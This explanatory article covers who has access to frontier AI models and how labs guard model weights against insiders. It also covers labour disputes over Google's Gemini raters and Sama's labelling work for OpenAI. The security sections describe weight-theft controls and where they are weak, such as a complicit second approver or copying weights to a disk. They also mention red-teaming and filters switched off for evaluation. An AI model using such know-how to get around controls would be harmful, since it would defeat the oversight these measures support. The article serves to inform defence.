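# Employees, contractors and access to sensitive work at AI labs

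## Who works on a frontier model, and how access is granted

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each employs researchers and engineers but also depends on people it doesn't pay directly, such as agency staff, workers who write and grade training examples, cloud and security suppliers, and outside testers. A lab's extended workforce is the people who work for it but are self-employed or paid by an agency or supplier. Google calls them TVCs, short for temps, vendors and contractors.

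Being on a lab's payroll does not determine a person's access to its models. A salaried recruiter may never use an unreleased model, while a freelance tester may spend two weeks with a version whose safety filters the lab has switched off. Legal responsibility can also extend beyond a lab's own employees, since the law may treat a lab as the joint employer of a supplier's staff if it controls their working conditions closely enough. Four questions are therefore worth asking separately about anyone who works near a model: what they do, what they can access, who is responsible for safety where they work, and whom they can tell if something looks wrong.

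### From training data to release

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a convenient example because Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its safeguards in some detail. The table lists who works with a model of this kind and what access their work ordinarily requires, though the access they actually have is sometimes much broader.

| Who | Where they come in | Who pays them | What they normally need to see |
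|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Every step | The lab | Code, experiment results, a running model |
| Security staff | Every step | The lab | Logs, access requests, device records |
| Agency staff | Support work at any step | An agency or vendor | A building, a laptop, the tools of one job |
| Data workers | Writing examples, grading answers | A labelling supplier, or themselves | Task instructions, prompts, model answers |
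| Cloud suppliers' staff | Training and serving the model | The cloud company | Machines and networks, not what runs on them |
| Security suppliers | Before and after release | Their own firm, from the lab's fee | A defined target to attack or watch |
| Evaluators | Mostly before release | Their own organisation, sometimes from the lab's fee | The model, at times without its safeguards |

According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the group's scoring of how much developers disclose, the training data for the Claude 4 models includes public web pages up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from users who had opted in, data that Anthropic generated itself, and data from labelling services and paid contractors. The last of these sources involves data workers, who write, label or grade the examples that a model learns from or that developers use to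 judge it. Data workers who grade are called raters.

About 50,000 data workers used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, generating around 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes a risk report Anthropic had just published. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model, which is more access than a rater needs to mark a fixed set of answers. Their suppliers had vetted them, but Anthropic had not.

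Employees carry out the training run, often on machines that a cloud company owns. The run produces the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the lab's monitoring or filters, which is why so much of the security effort goes into guarding them. Most researchers, though, don't need the weights as files. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties its safeguards to the capability of its models. The policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026) still lists non-binding plans from October 2024, including one to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic also requires its cloud partners to match its own controls, including role-based access, audit logging and protection against the partners' own insiders.

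Outsiders return when the model is nearly finished. Anthropic consulted people from Deloitte and SecureBio on the biological risks of Opus 4, and some of its external testers told it that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. Some firms now do this kind of work commercially. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming (simulated attack), model evaluation and security audits to frontier labs and governments. Evaluators who want to know what a model could do in the worst case need access to it without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Claude models running in a third party's test environment, deliberately without their cyber safeguards.

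Some evaluators see documents as well as models. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, based its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on an unredacted copy of the report and other materials that Anthropic supplied. Embedded evaluators have more access, since they work within the lab and can reach its internal systems and staff.

Security suppliers need much less access. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, helped Anthropic test the filters that would guard Opus 4 by having outside researchers test an older model with the same kind of filter. Threat-intelligence vendors need no internal access to watch public forums and black markets for working jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get round a model's safeguards.

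A lab's staff use a model before the public sees it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) puts this period of internal use at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual refusals.

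### How access builds up

The governing principle is least privilege, which means a person gets only the access their current task needs. Its opposite in practice is standing access, which stays open even when no one is using it. Labs build access in layers, and a new engineer encounters them roughly in this order.

Access starts with a badge and a laptop. The badge opens only some doors, and at Google its colour also distinguishes employees from temps, vendors and contractors (TVCs). Anthropic describes layered office security, guest management and laptops that it buys from vetted vendors and configures itself. These laptops run only programs that the company has approved in advance, a practice called allowlisting. This stops much ordinary malware from getting into the company's systems through an employee's machine.

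Each worker then gets an account, with one login for the company's systems. Logging in requires a physical security key, sessions expire, and access can also depend on the circumstances of a request. The account alone should give very little access. A role adds the permissions that go with a job, so an engineer on the billing system and an engineer on the training code have different permissions.

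Access can depend on a person's role, meaning the type of work they do, or on compartments, which are projects whose details only named people may see or discuss. OpenAI staff call their compartments "tents". Anthropic's 2024 plans combine both approaches, with several clearance levels, permissions for each role and compartments for each type of asset. They cover training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) as well as weights. The plans are meant to limit both the damage when an outsider takes over someone's account and what the account's rightful owner can do.

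Access to the weights also requires multi-party authorisation, meaning that at least two people must approve a sensitive action. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical key, give a justification, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who has stolen one employee's credentials still needs the second person's approval. This control is weaker against an employee who has a plausible reason and a colleague who approves such requests ten times a week, and weaker still if the colleague is complicit.

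Logging supports all of these controls. Anthropic collects security events centrally and sets automated alerts for unusual activity. Its 2024 plans also include decoys, such as fake model weights, that no one has a legitimate reason to open. But logs can have gaps. The Next Web reports that on the human feedback platforms, a flag meant for internal use turned off both the biological weapons filters and the recording of flagged traffic. For eleven months, reviewers could have found suspicious conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

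Egress control limits what data may leave a network, or which outside addresses the network may reach, and is meant to protect the weights when other layers of security have failed. The weights of a large model take up a lot of space, so a cap on outgoing traffic makes them slow to copy. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them takes a little over two hours over a line of one gigabit a second, but about nine days if the lab caps the flow at ten megabits a second, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing. Anthropic called its own bandwidth limits preliminary in 2025 and expected them to reach that level of protection only over time. Bandwidth limits do not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

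The last step is removing access when someone leaves, which means the lab has to cancel their badge, close their account, recover their laptop and withdraw every permission they have collected. Access that expires on its own makes this easier because the lab has less to remember. When a supplier's worker leaves, the lab may not know until the supplier tells it.

Removing access matters for people who stay, too. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, draw on case histories from personnel security and observe that most known insiders turned harmful after they joined, and that insiders typically acquire access beyond what their role gave them. A background check at hiring does little about either problem. Someone also has to check later whether people still need the access they have, for example when an engineer changes teams.

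It is hard to establish from outside who sets the access rules at a lab. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) searched labs' published safety frameworks for the controller of each safety function. They found plenty of information about how access rules are enforced, but no named party responsible for writing the rules and keeping them current. They note that such a party may well exist without being publicly identified.

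### What the labs claim these controls can stop

Anthropic counts more than 100 new controls in its 2025 package and singles out four:

- limits on outgoing bandwidth;
- two-party control over access to the weights;
- allowlisting of software on staff machines;
- stricter review of changes to code, with cryptographic signatures and a designated team responsible for critical parts.

More familiar measures supplement these, such as network segmentation, encryption, restricted storage locations and intrusion detection. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or close to it. Practices across the wider industry are less clear. Carlucci and colleagues assume that their generic lab uses "some combination" of bandwidth limits, multi-party access, hardware keys, segmentation and central monitoring, a list they drew from public materials by Anthropic, OpenAI and others. They present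 this as a modelling assumption, so it isn't evidence that any one lab uses all of these measures.

These are the labs' own descriptions. Anthropic reports that outside audits led to important suggestions for improving the design. It also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. Exceptions and bypasses are normal in a company of any size, but they mean that the list of controls may describe only the usual route to the weights.

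Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard covers only part of the insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. The standard is meant to stop most attackers who try to steal model weights, including criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic insiders". It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, insiders whom a state has compromised, and "sophisticated insiders".

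A footnote defines basic and sophisticated insiders by their access alone, although "sophisticated" suggests skill at espionage. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to them or can request time-limited access. By that definition, a junior engineer who is entitled to request one hour of access is sophisticated. So are the people who go through the two-party procedure, and Anthropic does not claim that the standard is sufficient against them.

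The procedure still has some use, because it leaves a record, requires a second person and ends access automatically, which presumably deters some people. But the exclusion is broader than it sounds, and Anthropic's argument for excluding hostile states does not apply to all of it. Anthropic argues that the model should add little to the harm those states could already do. If an engineer acting alone takes the weights, the harm depends on who ends up with them, and that could be anyone.

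Anthropic also widened the exclusion. According to the policy's change log, it amended the footnote on 14 May 2025, the same month it put the standard into effect. Until then the footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". When Anthropic announced the new protections, it said it would continue to improve defences against more sophisticated insiders. In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, it still wrote that defending against such people "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads that month's rewrite of the policy as demanding protection against insiders and recommending that the whole industry extend it up to and including the chief executive. Given the risk report, that protection looks like an aim rather than a description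 of Anthropic's current security.

It would help to know how many people the exclusion covers. Delaney and colleagues ask labs to report roughly how many employees and contractors can query an internal model, how many can retrain it, how many can access the weights and, separately, how many can use versions with weaker filters. They want the figures to go to regulators in confidence, because details of insider defences would also help a thief. Their proposal goes beyond what labs now report.

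### Safety culture, and what narrow access costs

Every layer above guards against people with access as a possible danger, but those who work closely with a model are also well placed to notice that a test went wrong or that a safeguard is off. Whether people notice, report and act on such hazards depends on their shared habits, which safety specialists call safety culture.

Habits are hard to observe from outside, so it is better to look for events, such as staff making reports, someone acting on them, and occasionally someone stopping the work. These events are also hard to interpret, because a year without reports may mean that there were no hazards or that staff have learned to keep quiet. The subject of the reports matters too. The insider programme in Anthropic's 2024 plans would give staff an incentive to report risks, chiefly those from one another. A company could run such a programme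 very well while discouraging complaints about its own launch schedule.

Action on a problem is better documented. After Anthropic found the gap in its feedback platforms, it used a model to check every human turn from the affected months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, according to The Next Web. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 that did not, plus 30 of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also raised its published risk assessment for February from "very low" to "low". There is little public information about stopping work. Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority that could widen a model's deployment, but no named authority that could narrow it.

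A small calculation shows how access and reporting pull against each other. The numbers are assumptions, chosen for illustration, and the people in it act independently. Let *n* people have access to something secret, and let each leak it in a given year with probability *p*. One person keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, all of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now suppose the secret contains a hidden hazard that each person would notice and report with probability *q*. By the same steps the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1% and *q* at 1%:

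| People with access | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that someone reports the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 makes a leak far less likely, but a report goes from nearly certain to something that probably won't happen. Because *q* is larger than *p* here, the chance of a report climbs early as the group grows, then flattens while the chance of a leak is still rising. Compared with 1,000 people, a group of 200 therefore keeps most of the chance of a report with under a third of the leak risk. A lab can also raise *q*. If each of 50 people would notice and report with probability 4%, perhaps because reporting is easy and no one has lost a job for it, the chance of a report is 87%, the same as for the group of 200, and the leak risk stays at 5%.

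Independence is the weakest assumption. If employees believe that management punishes bad news, *q* falls for all of them at once, and a thousand witnesses may be no more useful than a handful. *q* also varies between workers, since a rater who sees one answer at a time might never learn that the logging is off. A pool of 50,000 data workers with the same *p* would produce about fifty leaks a year, so for that group a lab has to rely on limiting what each worker can access.

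The trade-off also depends on what people can access. Stealing a model requires access to its weights, but people can notice most hazards from evaluation results, incident reports and safeguard settings. Restricting access to the weights therefore prevents few reports of hazards, but restricting access to test results prevents more, because it excludes people who might have noticed a problem.

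## Google's temps, vendors and contractors, and the raters who grade Gemini

Google was keeping its temps, vendors and contractors out of meetings, forums and internal systems years before it had a chatbot, partly to prevent leaks and partly because of employment law. The people who now grade answers from Gemini, Google's family of AI models, work under a similar arrangement, which affects what they can learn about the model and whom they can tell when it goes wrong.

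### Red badges and white badges

At Google's offices, full-time employees wore white badges and TVCs wore red ones. Two employees told Gizmodo that security guards often stood outside all-hands meetings to keep out people with red badges. The guards worked for a subcontractor and wore red badges themselves. TVCs also could not attend team offsites or TGIF, the weekly meeting where employees vote on questions to put to top executives. *Google’s caste system is bad for workers—and bad for Google, too*, a former contractor's essay in Quartz, also lists certain cafeterias and the campus store as off limits to TVCs.

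TVCs also could not see internal job postings, and three former TVCs told Business Insider that in April 2018 Google banned them from every internal forum on Google Groups, its mailing list and discussion service. Another said she could do only half of her job because she couldn't get into many of the company's systems.

That same month there was a shooting at YouTube, which Google owns. The following December a group of TVCs published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google's 'Shadow Workforce' of Contractors Demand Equality in Letter to CEO* (Stampler, 2018) reported that they asked for higher wages, equal benefits and the same information as employees, some of it a matter of life or death. Users of a discussion forum quoted a passage, apparently from the letter, that explains the phrase (MetaFilter's *Revealed*, 2018). It said that during the shooting the company sent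 real-time security updates only to full-time employees, and left TVCs out of a town hall meeting the next day. If that is accurate, a rule meant to protect trade secrets also kept security updates from people in the building.

By March 2019 Google had about 121,000 temps and contractors worldwide and 102,000 full-time employees, according to an internal document that the New York Times obtained (syndicated in the NZ Herald). Temps and contractors made up about 54% of the total, up from 49% of roughly 170,000 people the year before. Less information is available for later years. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, writes that the number of contractors on Google's projects isn't public. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, told Fraizer that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, an estimate Google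 hasn't confirmed.

### Why Google keeps its distance

Google explained its restrictions on temps, vendors and contractors (TVCs) in a training document for employees called "The ABCs of TVCs". One reason was insider threats, such as leaks of proprietary information. The other, as ITPro's *Google worried about insider threats from temporary workers and contractors* describes, was the risk that the law would treat Google as the joint employer of its suppliers' staff, which could make it liable for benefits. Google therefore told employees to keep TVCs out of important meetings and professional development training, and not to give them free T-shirts. In one example, an employee named Gary wants to thank the TVCs who helped his team reach a milestone. He must not give them shirts, because a gift counts as taxable income and Alphabet, Google's parent company, can't report the income of people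 it doesn't employ.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that runs union elections and rules on unfair labour practices, adopted a rule on joint employers in 2020. As Henderson (2025) explains in *Alphabet Workers Union-Communication Workers of America v. National Labor Relations Board*, two companies jointly employ a group of workers under this rule if they "share or codetermine" the essential terms of the job. To meet that test, a company must exercise substantial, direct and immediate control over at least one of those terms, which include wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision and direction. A joint employer must bargain with the workers' union, and it commits an unfair labour practice if it refuses.

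That list includes supervision and direction but not training. However, it is hard to train people week after week, correct their work and answer their questions without directing them. A cautious Google manager therefore has a reason to give a supplier a written specification and let the supplier explain it to the workers. Treating contractors well can also count against Google. In April 2019 the company announced that its US suppliers would have to give workers at least $15 an hour, eight days of paid sick leave, twelve weeks of paid family leave and comprehensive healthcare. OnLabor, a labour law website, soon pointed out that by requiring this Google appeared to exercise some control over contractors' pay and benefits.

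Google says it uses outside firms because some work is best done by specialised companies that have the expertise and can offer their own training and career paths. That is plausible for many kinds of work, but it doesn't explain why Google staff were told not to give contract workers T-shirts.

The separation also limited contact more than it limited Google's control over TVCs. Employees and contractors said that, in practice, Google decided what jobs TVCs did, when and where they did them, and often whether to discipline them. In the New York Times report, one temp said that a Google manager had harassed her for months. He then told her agency that he wanted her gone, and the agency quickly fired her.

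### The YouTube Music case

In July 2019 Google hired Cognizant, a professional-services company, to maintain the quality of YouTube Music's data with a team in Austin, Texas. In October 2022 the Alphabet Workers Union, which admits both Alphabet's employees and its subcontractors' staff, asked the NLRB for a union election among part of that team and named Google and Cognizant as joint employers.

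An NLRB regional director agreed in March 2023 that Google and Cognizant were joint employers, and in April the workers voted unanimously for the union. In July the Board declined to review the decision, because it also found that Google exercised direct control over the team's supervision, benefits and hours. An employer can't appeal such a finding directly to a court. It has to refuse to bargain, wait for the Board to rule the refusal illegal, and then contest the finding in its defence. Google and Cognizant took that route, and in January 2024 the Board ordered both to bargain.

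A month later the companies let the contract expire, after extending it several times, and the Austin project ended. Cognizant gives its staff five weeks to find another project before they have to leave, and the companies' lawyer later said he believed none of the group still worked there. Cognizant now does work for Google overseas under a different contract, including work the Austin team used to do.

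On 22 April 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the companies' challenge as moot and vacated the Board's order. Judge Henderson reasoned that the contract had ended, so the two companies no longer had a relationship that could make them joint employers of these workers. The judges had raised the question of mootness themselves, and every party argued that the case was not moot. Henderson called the timing "troubling" because the regional director had ruled at about the time of year when the companies usually renewed the contract. But legally, a contract that expires on its own terms is not considered a manoeuvre to escape a ruling.

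After two and a half years, no court had decided whether Google was a joint employer. The workers also got no compensation, because the Board had postponed deciding on it and the union had not asked the Board to reconsider. Eight other charges by the union, including claims of retaliatory firings, were outside the appeal, and the Board could still revive its finding against Google if it upheld any of them. Henderson also observed that Google and Cognizant can draft future contracts to avoid joint-employer status. The obvious way for a company to do this is to have even less to do with its suppliers' workers.

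### The Accenture ruling of 2026

A group of writers and designers who produce content for Google through the consultancy Accenture has got further. They voted 26 to 2 for the same union in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Google Jointly Employs Contract Workers, US Labor Board Rules* (2024) reported that a divided Board ruled in November 2024 that Google jointly employed them. They signed a contract with Accenture the next month, but Google took no part. On 8 April 2026 the Board decided that Google's refusal to bargain had broken the law (Murphy, Prouty and Mayer, *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC*, 2026).

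Smith's *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling* (2026) reports that Google did not object to these workers having a union but said that it didn't employ them and so had no place in the negotiations. Google also says it hasn't controlled their wages, schedules or benefits since they unionised, according to LRI Online's *A Joint Employer Fight Will Head From The NLRB To Court*. The union says, in The Stand's *NLRB affirms Google’s obligation to bargain* (2026), that Google has kept reorganising its operations to undermine the ruling while retaining full control over the work. The two sides may well be describing the same changes. If Google did step back from these workers after the ruling, the law gave it an incentive to do so.

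The dispute then moved to the federal courts, with petitions pending in two of them. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation picked the Ninth Circuit at random and sent the case there (*Consolidation Order*, 2026). The case was still open at the end of April 2026. It could end as the YouTube Music case did if Google's contract with Accenture expires before the judges rule.

### The raters who grade Gemini

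About 1,800 of the raters who grade Gemini worked for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, in early 2025. By May there were about 1,400. Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, joined in May 2023 as one of the first 25 "super raters". By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week. It turned to staffing agencies for more, so some raters had two companies between them and Google.

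Levario graded and rewrote the model's answers and drafted detailed instructions for training it. Hayes Hightower Cooper described similar work in The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*. He scored answers on criteria including grammar, clarity and sensitivity. One prompt was about which of two Indian cricketers was the better player, and the model's answer named Rohit Sharma based on batting averages, then Virat Kohli based on matches won. Another was about the weaknesses of different petri dishes for growing black mould. Prompts such as whether women should be allowed to have children required a "trust and safety" reading. Some raters also helped train Google's filters for hateful and violent material. Like most data workers, the raters needed to see only the prompt, the answer and the grading instructions.

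The raters who spoke to the Monitor attributed the time pressure to the number of tasks. In written testimony co-signed by seven colleagues, one described close to a thousand tasks a day. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, said that she and a team of four completed 12,000 in four days. If four people shared those evenly and worked eight hours a day, each had about 38 seconds per task, enough to notice a garbled sentence but not to check a claim about mould.

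Raters elsewhere report similar problems. TechEquity and the union AWU-CWA surveyed 160 US data workers across the industry for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The union isn't a neutral pollster, because it is trying to organise these workers, and people with grievances are more likely to answer. But contract workers at Appen and Accenture were already describing frantic deadlines in 2023 for reviewing answers from Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Some earned as little as $14 an hour.

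Pay at GlobalLogic depended on a rater's title and on whether they were hired directly or through an agency. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour, a dollar above Google's minimum for suppliers. Super raters, who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of work. Raters hired through an agency made about two-thirds as much as their colleagues after the agency took its cut. Levario was classed as temporary throughout his first year and got no paid time off or holiday pay. Cooper once went 28 days without a paycheck because neither his agency nor GlobalLogic would accept responsibility for paying him.

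### Prompts outside a rater's expertise

Until December 2024, raters could skip prompts far outside their expertise. Google then told GlobalLogic to end the practice, according to internal guidance that TechCrunch saw and Engadget summarised in *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Raters might now have to grade answers on specialist subjects they don't know, such as cardiology.

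Google replied that raters look at many things besides whether the content is right, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, as Android Authority reported. The first point is fair, since a layperson can tell whether an answer about heart drugs is readable and well organised. The second is less reassuring, because if Google uses the ratings to measure Gemini's quality rather than to train it, ratings from people who can't spot an error will still make the model look more accurate than it is. The distortion will be worst for fluent, wrong answers on specialised subjects, which are also the errors most likely to mislead a user. Google's statement was also about ratings, whereas the rewritten answers and instructions that Levario produced were for training.

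Raters knew less about their own work than this public exchange revealed. Several told the Monitor that when they were hired, it wasn't even clear how far removed they would be from Google. A recruiter told Mihai that she would provide "white-glove service for Google". After they started, raters were told to keep their work on Gemini secret, and one said they were not allowed to list Google on their résumés.

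### Layoffs and the dispute over organising

GlobalLogic had long encouraged its remote raters to talk to one another in online social channels. On 21 January 2025 Levario and other union members used those channels to send all 1,800 colleagues a survey on pay and working conditions. Two weeks later the company banned the use of social channels during working hours. In a recording that Fraizer reviewed, a manager told staff at an all-hands meeting to keep chatting about films, food and pets but said that money, days off and benefits were not "really work-appropriate". The recording matters legally because an employer may sometimes restrict conversation at work, but if it allows other non-work topics, it must also let people talk about their working conditions.

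The next day Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and by one o'clock the company had fired Levario. Fortune (2025) reported that the union took the case to the NLRB, alleging that GlobalLogic had fired him for raising pay issues and that his dismissal had frightened others into silence. When his team's workload went up, a colleague, Michael Bailey, remarked that it would be nice to still have the people the company had laid off. After a disciplinary meeting, he shared a recording of it in a private chat for union members. A team leader got into the chat and saw the recording, and GlobalLogic fired Bailey too. It also fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties might cost them the right to join the union.

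GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, so this account comes largely from the workers and the union, although recordings support parts of it. When the workers complained, the NLRB did not have enough members to decide cases because President Trump had removed one in January 2025. It was issuing decisions again by April 2026, as the Accenture ruling shows.

Hundreds of raters lost their jobs in the first months of 2025. More than 200 others were laid off in at least two rounds that August, according to Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, a summary of reporting by WIRED. Andrew Lauzon, who had joined in March 2024, got an email saying that his contract was over. When he asked why, he was told there was a "ramp-down on the project". Some of those affected suspected retaliation for the union campaign, but the timing alone can't show whether the reason was retaliation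 or a project cut.

Google said both times that its suppliers employed the raters. In May 2025 it said that they worked for Hitachi, which was responsible for their conditions. In September a spokesperson, Courtenay Mencini, said that they worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, "not Alphabet". Google had little choice but to say this while fighting joint-employer claims in court, because any promise to look into the raters' conditions would suggest that it had the power to change them. Even if the raters win, their position is weak, because they would probably have to bargain with each supplier separately and Google could cancel GlobalLogic's contract. In 2023 organisers accused Alphabet of illegally ending the contract work of most of its Google Help staff while those workers were trying to unionise (Alba and Eidelson, 2023, *‘Incredibly suspicious’: A union is accusing Google of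 violating labor law*).

### Can raters reach the people who fix the model?

Gemini raters can quickly report the model's failures to the people who can fix them through their ratings, although critics of this arrangement sometimes claim that those who see the failures first have no such route. When a rater marks an answer as wrong and rewrites it, the correction goes into data for Google's use. One rater at GlobalLogic compared the job to that of lifeguards on a beach and said that engineers wouldn't have time to gather the feedback themselves. Allison Harbin, a former teacher with a doctorate, said that GlobalLogic presented one of her edited answers to Google executives, although she got no credit for it.

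The form on a rater's screen has room only for faults in the answer being graded. A rater might also notice that the grading instructions reward confident mistakes, that no one on the team can judge the chemistry prompts, or that the same dangerous error has come up forty times in a week. Faults in the process and patterns across many answers are more useful to an engineer than another low score, but to report them a rater would have to go through a team leader at GlobalLogic, and perhaps through an agency first. Google says it wants to hear about inappropriate conduct involving its extended workforce, which is a different matter from flaws in a model.

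Raters also have trouble seeing patterns. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic's content moderators are no longer allowed to ask each other too many questions, even though they must maintain 97% accuracy. Raters who can't compare what they see will tend to mistake a recurring failure for an isolated one.

All three dismissals at GlobalLogic followed disputes over pay, workload or the union, and Fraizer mentions no one who lost a job for reporting a fault in Gemini. The dismissals are therefore weaker evidence for the claim than they first appear. But a rater deciding whether to raise an awkward problem may not distinguish between the two kinds of complaint. Levario used a formal complaints channel and was out of work within hours of the reply.

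Joint-employer law explains only part of the gap. It gives Google a reason not to train raters directly, supervise them or sit in their meetings, but much less reason to refuse their reports. Letting raters write to Google about faults in Gemini would not give it control over their wages, hours or discipline. The legal risk would come from replying, because an engineer who tells a rater what to do differently is arguably directing the work. Google could reduce that risk by sending its answer through GlobalLogic.

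## Labelling harmful material: OpenAI's supplier in Kenya and xAI's own staff

A lab that wants its raters closer to its engineers could hire them directly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this with many of the data workers for its chatbot, Grok, and calls them AI tutors. In 2021, OpenAI instead paid a supplier whose workers in Kenya labelled violent and sexual text. Both groups had to handle material that most people would avoid, so comparing them gives some idea of how direct employment affects data workers.

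### The Sama contracts

GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor at OpenAI, had learned from hundreds of billions of words from the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. No team could clean that much text by hand. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) explains that OpenAI decided to train a separate AI system to detect harmful text. People read and label examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and the detector learns from their labels. Developers can then use it to check a chatbot's answers before users see them, or to check the training data for later models.

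From November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with labelling staff in Kenya, Uganda and India that marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. Three contracts worth about $200,000 in total covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers did the labelling, with one team for each subject. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. The workers needed very little access, because they could do the job with only the passages and a set of labelling rules, without using a model.

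Perrigo drew on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, and interviews with four Sama employees who asked to stay anonymous. The companies dispute several points.

| | Workers and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Says it set no productivity targets |
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Says pay was Sama's responsibility |
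| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, at any time | Understood that one-to-one counselling was available |
| Why the work ended | Managers blamed press coverage of Sama's work for Facebook | OpenAI had asked for illegal images | Says there was a miscommunication about the images |

At 250 passages a shift, a worker has just over two minutes to consider each one, assuming no breaks. At 70, a worker has nearly eight. A 1,000-word passage takes about four minutes to read, so workers could have reached 250 only if most passages were short. Both figures might be accurate if 70 was the formal requirement and workers did far more to earn commission, which depended partly on speed.

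OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama says the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Agents, the most junior labellers, made up most of the teams. They earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170), plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. After tax, that came to at least $1.32 an hour, or $1.44 if they exceeded every target. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

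All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them, and one had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. The project was small relative to the harm they describe. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours, or about 50 nine-hour shifts for each of 36 people.

OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty, that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content and that specially trained workers would handle it. Sama could truthfully tell OpenAI that it punished no one for refusing, but a worker who left the project for milder material would lose the $70 bonus, which made up nearly 30% of an agent's basic salary and bonus combined. Most of the team lost the bonus when the project ended.

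### The image order and the end of the work

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a different OpenAI project, which involved collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images, some of them illegal under US law, and OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents an image. According to a billing document, the sample included images categorised as "C4", OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. Others showed rape, bestiality or graphic death.

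Sama says that the original agreement didn't mention illegal content and that OpenAI added instructions referring to "some illegal categories" after the work had started. Sama's East Africa team raised concerns with executives straight away, and the company ended the pilot and gave notice on all its other OpenAI projects. It also dismissed staff who had accepted the request without going through the proper channels. OpenAI says that it never wanted C4 images and told Sama so as soon as it heard of the attempt to collect them. It also says that it didn't open the files, so it can't confirm whether the batch contained any. Both companies say that something went wrong in the instructions, but they disagree about who caused it.

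Four employees heard from their managers that Sama was instead ending the OpenAI work because of a TIME investigation of its content moderation for Facebook. TIME published the investigation on 14 February, and three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the work. The dates fit the managers' explanation well, but they don't rule out Sama's, because the image pilot took place in the same month. Sama was already losing customers over the Facebook story, which gave it an extra reason to drop a client that seemed to be asking it to handle more disturbing content.

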